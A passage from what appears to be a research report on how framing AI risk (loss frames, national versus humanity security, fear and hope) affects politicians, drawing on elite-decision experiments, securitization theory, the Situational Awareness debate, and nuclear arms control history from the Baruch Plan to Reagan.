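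Other researchers have found politicians somewhat steadier than other people. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) found that Dutch MPs departed from strictly rational choice in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but by less than other people did. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians were less inclined than students to gamble over losses. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer made the broadest comparison, pooling experiments run on both elites and ordinary citizens. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* reports that the effects differed significantly in only 19 of his 162 comparisons, and that this result survived many further checks. Samples of politicians are often small, so some real differences could have escaped notice. Still, the experiments on the public in the previous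 section are probably a better guide to how politicians think than one might expect. Politicians differ from the public most in their circumstances, including what they already know and what they stand to lose.

### Whether fear of losing favours a sprint

These results suggest that race narratives could push leaders toward risky AI policies. A leader who believes the country is falling behind China in AI would see careful regulation as accepting a certain loss, and a sprint as a gamble that could restore the lead or end in disaster. If the leader chose as the MPs did in the disease problem, they would choose the sprint.

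By the same reasoning, extinction warnings may backfire. Regulation brings fairly certain losses now, in slower growth and angry companies, while carrying on as before could lead to no loss or the loss of everything. A leader who sees both options as losses may again prefer the gamble. On this account, campaigners would do better to present safety rules as a way to secure a reliable benefit for the country, which is closer to a positive vision.

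People buy insurance against unlikely disasters, and prospect theory explains this by their tendency to give small probabilities too much weight. This tendency may be weaker in politicians. Vis and Stolwijk's review chapter, *In 'A League of Their Own?'*, reports that Dutch MPs were less prone than students to overweight very small probabilities. A warning that rests on a small chance of catastrophe might therefore move an MP less than it moves a voter.

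The data show that politicians take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, but the rest of these arguments is conjecture. In the disease problem, the probabilities are known and the two options have the same average result. Neither is true of the choice between an AI sprint and a safety rule. The disease problem also describes the same outcomes in different words (an equivalency frame), whereas a race narrative stresses some considerations over others (an emphasis frame).

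It is also unclear what leaders would count as a loss. Linde and Vis found that MPs judged gains and losses from a reference point that depended more on votes than on policy. A minister who is doing well in the polls could hear that the nation is losing the AI race and feel no loss. If so, the danger of a reckless sprint is greatest when falling behind in AI would also make a leader lose the next election, though nobody has tested this.

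### Whether politicians keep what they have started

Prospect theory is discouraging for advocates of caution, but two of the other results look more helpful for keeping an AI law in force after it passes. The MPs favoured existing programmes and existing plans, so they might also keep an AI safety institute or a reporting rule once it existed.

In the loan experiment, a government had put $500 million into helping small businesses and had recovered either $450 million or $300 million. Officials wanted another $100 million for one more year and forecast that this would recover both the shortfall and the new money. MPs were more willing than citizens to approve the extra money. If they had been chasing losses, more of them should have approved it when the shortfall was larger. But 81% approved when it was $200 million and 86% when it was $50 million, a difference that could be chance. They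 may have trusted the forecast or been used to renewing programmes. Even among MPs who disliked government intervention in the economy, 81% approved.

MPs prefer current policy about as much as citizens do. They chose between a plan with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and one with 5% growth and a 5% deficit, and about two-thirds preferred whichever plan the researchers described as already in place. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians favor the status quo more than citizens do, but the gap is only three points and the margins of error overlap.

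Both results concern people who imagine continuing an existing policy, but a new government may have campaigned against it. Biden's executive order on AI was revoked even though it was the status quo. The preference for the status quo also isn't specific to safety measures. In a country without an AI law, it favours having no law, and it would protect a large AI development programme as much as a safety agency. A modest rule adopted early is probably easier to defend than the same rule would be to introduce later, but the experiments don't show that it would last.

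In another task, MPs could fund a community centre in six months with $10 million or wait two years for a larger sum. On average they wanted about $14.3 million before they would wait, and citizens wanted $14.6 million. Reminding MPs of an election made no reliable difference. These results cast doubt on the idea that politicians are too short-sighted to act on distant risks, but they are weak reassurance because two years is short compared with the time some risks from AI may take to appear.

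### What officials already believe about AI

Officeholders already have beliefs about AI when they encounter a frame, and surveys give some idea of what those beliefs are. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

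At the same time, the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The surveys can't show whether this worry produced the support for regulation, because officials had also seen a year of news coverage and many had probably used a chatbot. The surveys do show that officials' views can shift substantially in a year when the technology changes, even without a controlled messaging campaign.

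Across both surveys, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation, while 62% thought it would be good for American innovation. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about the effects but disagreed more about the remedies, which matches the previous section's finding that concern about a problem is separate from support for a policy. Officials were least sure about war, with about a quarter answering "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict or the chance of a great-power war. Race narratives depend on these questions, so officials without settled views may be especially open to them, though Hatz and colleagues did not test this.

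Results were similar for state legislators in a survey that Jacobson and colleagues ran in late 2021 and early 2022. Of the 129 who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Given two statements to choose between, 73% chose the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one that called its benefits tremendous and its risks manageable. Only about 2% of those invited took part, and those who did probably care more about AI policy than their colleagues do.

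Jacobson and colleagues published their results in January 2026 and Hatz and colleagues in 2025, but the answers in both studies are three to five years old. Newer evidence comes mainly from documents. *Regulating AI* compares the risks in state committees' reports with a catalogue of risks from academic research. These reports show what a committee was willing to publish, which may be more cautious or more optimistic than its members' private views.

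In the surveys by Hatz and colleagues, 57% of local officials thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make one. Such officials have low efficacy in Witte's terms, so more alarm would do little unless it came with a decision they could take and enough information to take it.

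## Security framing: protecting a nation or protecting humanity

Unlike many of the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed, national security officials are well placed to act on a warning about AI. They have money, legal powers and long practice at acting quickly and in secret, so campaigners who present AI as a security issue reach people who can do something about it. The officials' response depends a great deal on whether they think they are protecting one country or everyone. The evidence on this comes mainly from historical cases and published texts, and the closest experiments deal with climate change and ordinary citizens.

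### How an issue becomes a security issue

Presenting an issue as a threat to survival can make measures outside normal politics seem justified. As the Cold War ended, scholars in Copenhagen developed securitization theory to explain how this works. Ole Wæver sketched it in 1989, and he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde gave it its full form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Baele and Thomson explain in *Securitization Theory* that Wæver drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences change the world instead of describing it, as "I do" does at a wedding. In the same way, a head of government who declares something a threat to the nation's survival changes what the state may do about it. The theory sets aside whether the danger is real. For Wæver, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so".

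The process starts when a speaker, such as a leader, an agency or a pressure group, claims that something threatens the survival of a referent object, meaning whatever needs protection, such as a state or a way of life. The speaker also asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or war. The theory calls this attempt a securitizing move. It succeeds if an audience accepts both the danger and the measures, which depends partly on the speaker's standing and the circumstances.

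The best-known extinction warning, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, has most of these parts. The speakers were scientists and company heads, the referent object was humanity and the threat was extinction. But the speakers asked only that the world give the risk the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, and they named no measure for an audience to authorise.

Advocates who want governments to treat AI as an emergency are using securitization, a method that its first theorists, Wæver and his colleagues, distrusted. These theorists thought it let leaders escape ordinary democratic argument, and they preferred "desecuritization", which means moving an issue out of emergency mode and back into normal bargaining.

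Securitization theory is vague about who the audience is. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* describes this as a gap that makes it hard to show why some attempts at securitization succeed and others fail. The gap matters for AI because voters, a parliament and a national security council could each judge the same warning differently, and only some of them can authorise a response.

### Why humanity is a harder object to protect

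Securitization usually happens between states. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) attribute this to the ease with which states can present each other as threats, and to the difficulty speakers have finding an audience when the referent object, the thing to be protected, is as small as one person or as large as the whole world. The article introduces the term macrosecuritization for security claims above the level of the state. Humanity framing makes all of humanity the referent object.

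Macrosecuritization also covers claims on behalf of something larger than a nation but smaller than the species. Cold War leaders spoke for the free world or for socialism, and each side's universal cause required the defeat of the other. A speaker can therefore sound as if the whole world is at stake while still identifying a rival state as the danger. Humanity framing differs from nation framing in more than the size of the group it protects:

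| | Nation framing | Humanity framing |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | One country, or a country and its allies | Everyone |
| Source of the danger | A rival, or a technology in a rival's hands | The technology itself |
| Usual measures | Military strength, deterrence, secrecy | Mutual restraint and shared rules |
| Role of other great powers | Opponents | Partners whose consent is necessary |

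### Sears's argument

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, soon after finishing his doctorate, asked why states so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. The abstract of his dissertation, which appears in the obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, sets out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. No world authority can speak and act for humanity, so the great powers together decide whether anyone acts on a threat to all. (In a separate paper he defined great powers as states able to destroy humanity, and counted the United States, Russia and China.)
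2. Leaders of these states hear two competing accounts of the same danger, one about the survival of humanity and one about the survival of the nation. The accounts differ over what needs protection, what threatens it and what to do.
3. Three conditions influence which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups behind each account are and what they want, and what leaders themselves believe about the threat.
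4. If the humanity account prevails, the great powers have room to agree on extraordinary action. If the national account prevails, their rivalry leads them to put their own power and security first.
5. Humanity framing therefore fails when conditions favour the national account, and in Sears's phrase, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

The fifth step suggests that alarm alone may not produce cooperation. On Sears's account, leaders may be very afraid of the weapon and still do the wrong thing because they fear a rival more.

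Sears studied three cases in depth: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72), and AI since 2014. He looked more briefly at seven others. He judged that humanity framing had at least partly succeeded on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and biological weapons. He judged that it had failed on atomic energy, global warming, the later "climate emergency", the prohibition of nuclear weapons, biodiversity, and AI. Four successes in ten is a better record than the thesis might suggest, and it shows that national framing is not always more effective.

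### How well the cases support it

Belfield (2023), a researcher on extreme risks at Cambridge, questions two of these judgements in *Nathan Sears*, an admiring tribute. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, so it is odd to count the convention as a success. The treaty reached law on the ladder of outcomes but failed at enforcement. Belfield also asks why the limits on anti-missile defences are missing, since the superpowers clearly cooperated on them. With only ten verdicts, changing one or two alters the pattern a good deal.

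A deeper problem with the coding is that a scholar who already knows an arms race followed will readily conclude that the national account prevailed among leaders. Sears wanted to use the prevailing account to explain the outcome, but if the evidence that the national account prevailed is that states kept arming, the explanation only restates the result. A fairer test would have readers classify leaders' speeches and private papers from before each decision, without knowing how the case ended. AI is the one main case that Sears classified while it was still going on, so its outcome can't yet confirm his thesis.

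Part of the thesis may also be true by definition. Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which a credible speaker presents an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not respond strongly enough to remove the danger. Since an inadequate response is part of the definition, saying that such failures leave people in danger proves nothing. The claim that nation framing causes these failures is substantive and needs separate evidence. The definition also overlooks cases in which humanity framing fails but another argument gets the danger under control.

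Other scholars explain the same failures differently. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but puts more weight on timing. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, points out that in the 1940s leaders did not agree that the atomic bomb endangered everyone. Truman was half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on the bomb. The burden of keeping it also falls largely on future generations, while present leaders enjoy the benefits. On this account, even a perfectly chosen frame might have failed. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, blame the system of states. In their nuclear and climate cases, it inclines policymakers to "eternalize" global threats, or treat them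 as permanent.

The distinction between the two accounts is also less sharp than Sears's argument requires. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that national security and the security of humanity are often intertwined, because a state that lets civilisation collapse has failed to secure its own survival, the core aim of national security. A campaigner who accepts this would tell a defence minister that uncontrolled AI threatens the minister's own country along with every other.

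In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) fear that if humanity framing succeeded, a "global security elite" at the top of the existing international order would decide who counts as humanity and what its protection requires. They add that risks, unlike threats, are distant and uncertain, so emergency politics directed at risks might have no natural end. Governments can also use a worldwide security claim for their own purposes. After September 2001, for example, China's leaders began to present unrest in Xinjiang, which they had previously called separatism, as part of the global fight against terrorism.

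### The dispute over "Situational Awareness"

Sears's thesis was used in an argument about AI in the summer of 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*, which predicted superintelligence within a few years. He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected the government to take over its development in a secret programme called "the Project", and he briefly dismissed pausing. The essay uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Three of its seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to AI destroying humanity.

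Critics who work on AI safety replied that the same account prevails in the cases Sears counts as failures. In their view Aschenbrenner was helping to bring about the future he described as inevitable, since securitization works by persuading people. Without the alarm, governments might never fund anything as expensive as the Project. They added that expert communities have influenced such contests before. Atomic scientists campaigned for international control in the 1940s but lost to officials who favoured a national arsenal, and once the subject became secret, those who wanted safety had little say.

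They also attacked the essay's main reassurance, that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. Leaders who believe national survival depends on supremacy may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after the Nazi bomb programme had failed.

Defenders of Aschenbrenner, and some undecided readers, answered with two practical points. The first was that humanity framing might not be feasible. One reader thought that a Republican administration would dismiss AI safety as a left-wing cause, and that only security officials had enough influence with Republicans to change this. The second was that those officials may also be the only people able to impose secure data centres or control over the most advanced models. The critics conceded that they were pessimistic about humanity framing under Trump, but replied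 that its poor chance of success doesn't make a dangerous strategy safe. Many useful measures, such as better cybersecurity at AI companies, don't require an emergency.

The two sides talk past each other partly because they disagree about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could do it within months if they had a lead of a year or two. Someone who believes that will see China as the greater danger and a national programme as a reasonable way to deal with both China and the control problem, while someone who thinks control may take decades, or may be impossible, will see the same programme as a quicker route to disaster. Whether they frame AI security as protecting a nation or protecting humanity therefore depends on a technical forecast, which the history of the atomic bomb can't settle.

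### "Superintelligence Strategy" and its critic

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, tries to make loss of control over AI a matter of national security, alongside rivalry between states and terrorism. Hendrycks is a prominent advocate of AI safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was the Scale AI chief whose letter to Trump presented AI as a race. The paper's central proposal is deterrence, in which each great power refrains from a dash for superintelligence because the others would sabotage it. It also proposes measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and others, and to keep the country competitive. The paper still treats the nation as what must be protected but asks for restraint, a combination that Sears's thesis leaves little room for.

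Leicht replied a week later in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He mainly questioned the deterrence scheme's premise that security agencies will inevitably take charge of AI, and saw little sign of that happening at the time. Military contracts for AI were a tiny share of the defence budget, and Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for data centres, almost entirely in terms of civilian benefits. Private investors were already paying for progress, so the government had less reason to step in than it had with the atomic bomb.

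Leicht then asked who gains from the prediction. Established AI companies gain protection from new competitors if they become trusted government suppliers. Defence contractors gain sales, and Wang's company had just won a large military AI contract. Safety advocates gain a way to reach Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product but might want a strategic weapon to be reliable. Once enough people repeat the prediction, others rewrite their proposals to fit it, and the policy is adopted without anyone having argued that it is a good idea.

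Leicht's reasons for caution overlap with Sears's but focus more on domestic politics. Secrecy shuts out outside experts and voters, and officials rarely give back powers or budgets once they have them. A military contest may also compromise safety, cause conflict with other states, and damage the competitive industry that put America ahead. Leicht's evidence of official restraint dates from early 2025, before the AI Action Plan and its talk of "global dominance", so it describes that period better than the present, but his account of how a forecast becomes a policy doesn't depend on it.

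*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they create a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Safety campaigners who use security language to get a meeting may therefore also strengthen their opponents' case against the rules they want.

### A language of enemies and a language of risks

Leicht wants AI kept in ordinary politics, while Sears's followers want emergency action on behalf of everyone. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) found something between the two in American documents. They counted how often passages in 25 texts by government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and news organisations fitted each of 30 themes. One group of texts uses the language of threats, with an identifiable enemy, urgency and exceptional measures. Another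 uses the language of risks, in which harm is possible, has many causes and calls for monitoring and regulation.

The contrast is clearest between Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. The figures are shares of all coded passages in each document.

| Theme | Biden's executive order | Security commission's report |
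|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |

The commission's report mentions China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mostly from each institution's purpose, although it may also reflect who was president, and their sample is too small to separate the two. Counts like these describe how officials write, but they can't show that the wording caused any policy, and Trump revoked the document with the most regulatory language.

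The scientific and technical texts mostly focused on humanity, but some framed AI as a threat and others as a risk. The 2023 extinction statement used the language of threats. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, also warned of catastrophe but proposed research and international governance instead of emergency action. A speaker can therefore call for protecting humanity without calling for emergency politics.

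Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of security language depends less on whether it promises to protect a nation or humanity than on how speakers describe the threat and what measures they ask for. A government that wants to protect its own citizens from AI-designed pathogens may require safeguards in models and stricter screening of DNA orders, which would protect other countries too. If it orders companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, it also keeps those models from terrorists. States gave up biological weapons programmes out of national interest before they negotiated a treaty, which suggests that nation framing can be a step towards cooperation. But if a government cares most about beating its rival to transformative AI, the same framing makes agreement harder. Most of these examples are hypothetical, but they suggest that campaigners would do better to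 ask whether a measure would still help if every rival copied it, as stronger safeguards would and a crash programme to build superintelligence first would not, than to avoid national security framing altogether.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to frame AI in terms of risks because they expect this to support longer-lasting and more cooperative policy. Many AI rules, including the requirement in Biden's executive order to report large training runs, resemble normal practice in aviation and medicine and can be justified without appeals to survival.

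### Experiments on climate change as a security issue

Climate campaigners tried security framing before AI campaigners did, partly to win over conservatives. Researchers have tested it on ordinary citizens by randomly assigning them to different messages, which isn't possible with historical cases. Myers and colleagues, in *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012), gave 1,127 Americans a news article that presented climate change as a danger to the environment, to public health or to national security. Each article also described the benefits of acting. The health version was the most effective at producing hope and other feelings that go with support for action. The security version tended to anger people who already doubted or dismissed climate change, the group it was meant to win over.

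Gainous and Merry (2022) found in an experiment that security framing had opposite effects on supporters of the two American parties. Lindahl and colleagues (2026) tested it in six European countries and found no effect on average. An average of zero can mean that nobody responded, or that positive effects in one group cancelled out negative effects in another. A campaigner trying to persuade particular legislators needs to know which of these happened.

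In *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames in the Face of a Climate Change Denial Counter-Frame* (2016), McCright and colleagues tested four frames (security, economic opportunity, public health and Christian stewardship) with and without a message denying climate change. The frames had little or no effect on people's beliefs, while the denial message lowered both belief in climate change and support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives. Any small gain from a security frame is therefore unlikely to last once opponents argue back forcefully.

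A mismatch between messenger and message may explain some of these results. Doubters tend to associate climate change with environmentalists and political opponents, so when a message about it uses the language of national defence, they may suspect that someone is using their own values to manipulate them. In Witte's model, such suspicion is one way people control fear. Different reactions by party fit this explanation, since people use party as a quick guide to whom to trust. But people who don't believe in a danger might be just as annoyed by any message that makes it sound bigger. Researchers could separate the two explanations by attributing the same text to a retired general for some readers and to an environmental campaigner for others.

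Security language may suit AI better, because AI's military uses are obvious and defence officials who raise them are speaking in their usual terms. A mismatch between speaker and language is more likely when safety advocates adopt security language to reach Republicans, as Leicht suspects some do. Officeholders who know an advocate's earlier arguments may notice the change. These experiments, in which strangers read a single article, can't show how much that would harm the advocate.

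## Fear and hope in nuclear arms control

Historians of nuclear policy can study evidence that experiments on messages don't capture, including the secret estimates that presidents read, the cables that Soviet leaders exchanged and what Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary after watching a frightening film. Most of these records are American, because Soviet archives are much less open. Each episode happened only once, so nobody can check how the same leader would have reacted to a different message.

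### International control, 1944 to 1946

Physicists warned leaders about an arms race before anyone had used the atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to begin talks with the Soviet Union on "international control", meaning common rules and institutions for atomic energy. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing the subject with Soviet citizens.

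After Hiroshima, the idea of international control of nuclear technology quickly became respectable. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) attribute this partly to fear that the next war would wipe out whole cities. But the last war had also discredited ordinary diplomacy, the United States was already setting up bodies such as the United Nations, and the scientists who had built the bomb used their enormous prestige to campaign for control. Many people also hoped that nuclear technology would bring cheap electricity and new medicines.

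The result was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, largely drafted for the State Department. He and his colleagues thought inspectors could not police a world in which every country ran its own uranium mines and plants, so they proposed a different system:

- A UN Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb.
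- Countries could build power stations under licence, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons.
- The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.
- The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in stages once the Authority existed.

This was a warning with a detailed remedy, which is what the fear appeal research recommends, although denaturing turned out not to work.

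President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, the drafters had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added punishments that no great power could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as an early step, before the United States had given up much.

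Baruch (1946) appealed to both fear and hope in *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the UN on 14 June 1946. He offered "a choice between the quick and the dead" and "the promise of a new life", but admitted that terror had never stopped people from using a new weapon. A week later, The Spectator (1946) called for "a truce to great speeches" and a close study of the facts.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to destroy all atomic bombs within three months, which would have disarmed only the United States. In December, six months after Baruch presented his plan, the UN commission approved it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made that vote useless.

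Better wording would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets, and in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from late 1946 in which he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, refined their own proposal for inspections. Stalin also told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. But forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

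Americans were afraid but still wanted to keep the weapon. In September 1945 about 70% of them opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway. Officials worried less about an arms race than the scientists did, because General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, and others believed the Soviet Union was many years behind. In Witte's terms, they judged the threat remote and so considered it no further, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

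Secretary of State James Byrnes came round to cooperation after finding that the bomb didn't help him in negotiations with Moscow, so he too was persuaded by something other than fear. Truman reacted badly to Oppenheimer's personal display of horror, calling him a "cry-baby scientist" after he spoke of having blood on his hands. The American evidence mostly fits Sears's reading of this episode as a defeat for humanity framing.

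### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower's advisers wanted him to be frank with the public about the hydrogen bomb. He found their early drafts too grim and asked for something more hopeful. He began his speech to the UN on 8 December 1953 with the destructive power of the American stockpile. He then proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, farming and medicine.

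Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, describes Atoms for Peace as a modified successor to the Baruch Plan and says it pushed disarmament into the background. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with a smaller role than Oppenheimer had imagined. It inspects and regulates nuclear activities but doesn't own uranium mines, partly because uranium had proved too common for anyone to control.

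The IAEA has lasted almost seventy years. Countries that joined could expect training and technology, which gave them a reason to defend it, and the nuclear powers did not have to give up any weapons. The Soviet Union dismissed the programme as American propaganda but joined the agency anyway. Most countries later agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and they relied on the agency's inspectors to check compliance.

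Atoms for Peace also helped spread the means of making bombs. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan as countries that received peaceful help and later built weapons. India is the clearest case because the plutonium for its 1974 test came from a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. France fits less well because it had already set up its own atomic energy commission in 1945. Other suppliers would have spread some of the technology without Eisenhower's programme.

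The vision did not slow the arms race either. The combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from more than 100 warheads in 1949 to more than 10,000 ten years later. Atoms for Peace succeeded as an institution but did not reduce the danger that Eisenhower had described at the start of his speech.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket able to reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States, a supposed shortfall that became known as the missile gap. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, traces the mistake to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real success of the Soviet tests.

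Leaders mostly received this warning as numbers. A secret 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the Office of the Historian, gave three projections. In the highest, Soviet missiles would be able to cripple most American bomber bases by about mid-1961. The table compares the 1960 forecasts, as recorded in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), with the Office of the Historian's September *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961).

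| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, 1961 | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| US Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

Even the lowest of these figures was probably too high, and the gap actually favoured the United States. The American Prospect (1994) reports that a later estimate in 1961 found only four Soviet ICBMs in place, all on low alert.

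John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the missile gap meant "gambling with our survival", Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. He preferred the Air Force's figures to the others available, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. His opponent, Vice President Richard Nixon, did not rebut the claim because doing so would have revealed how the United States was spying on the Soviet Union, according to the National Park Service. Secrecy therefore kept the people best placed to correct the false warning from doing so in public.

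Soon after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no missile gap. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* describes the uproar that followed. Kennedy said it was too early to judge, and the build-up went ahead. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough, but Kennedy's science adviser suggested about ten times as many. The head of the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 of the new Minuteman missiles. McNamara settled on 1,000, which one of his advisers later called a round number.

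Fear of a rival won funding faster than any other message in this history. Bird and Bird note that the shock of 1957 led the government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes and to spend more on science and student aid. Rivalry between the armed services and pressure from Congress probably determined how many missiles to build, since the number stayed high after officials knew the missile gap was false. Warnings about a rival resemble the loss frames that made MPs more willing to gamble. Their results have lasted, with about 400 Minuteman missiles still in their silos. None of these results count on the ladder of outcomes, because they are forms of racing.

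### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

The September 1961 estimate that discredited the missile gap also put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Western Europe. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could destroy Europe but had few missiles that could hit the United States from Soviet soil. Historians usually give this imbalance as one of his reasons for secretly putting medium-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, along with his wish to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. If so, the American build-up that followed the mistaken belief in a missile gap helped cause the Cuban missile crisis.

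In October 1962 Kennedy learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. After thirteen days Khrushchev agreed to remove them in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders had experienced the danger directly, which campaigners cannot arrange, and had waited hours for each other's messages while their forces stood ready to fire.

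In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In a speech that month, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and promised not to be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

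The hotline and the test ban treaty were modest remedies that addressed what had frightened people. The hotline dealt with slow messages, and the treaty dealt with radioactive fallout, which had been turning up in children's milk. Negotiators left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, which had also helped defeat the Baruch Plan. The United States carried out most of its 1,054 tests after the treaty. The treaty's success also depended on Khrushchev, who had his own reasons to sign, including a bitter quarrel with China.

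The Cuban missile crisis made leaders more cautious, but it also encouraged the Soviet Union to build more weapons. Soviet leaders had backed down partly because they had fewer missiles than the United States, and over the next fifteen years they built a larger arsenal.

### Reagan, the freeze and "The Day After"

Reagan entered office in 1981 promising to build up American forces. Opponents rallied around the nuclear freeze, a proposal drafted in 1980 by the defence researcher Randall Forsberg that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters could easily understand the demand, and in June 1982 as many as a million people marched for disarmament in New York. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but three weeks later it voted to release money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected the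 freeze that autumn.

Reagan thought a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. In March 1983 he offered a different response to the fear of nuclear war by proposing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield that would destroy missiles in flight and make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He called it a vision of the future that offered hope. It was a threat narrative with a hopeful remedy, because the shield would have no purpose without the missiles. Soviet leaders saw it as a threat, since a country safe behind a shield could strike first without fearing retaliation. The United States spent about $30 billion on the programme over the next decade and never built the shield.

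#### What the diary records

Reagan watched "The Day After", a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, at Camp David more than a month before it was broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) called it "very effective" and said it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war".

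By 18 November, two days before about 100 million Americans saw the film, Reagan was calling it "anti-nuke" propaganda. He planned to "take it over" by having George Shultz, the secretary of state, go on television afterwards to present it as support for existing policy. Gizmodo takes the two diary entries to mean that the film confirmed Reagan's tough line, which is fair as far as policy goes. The film upset him greatly, but he took his distress as a reason to hold to what he already believed.

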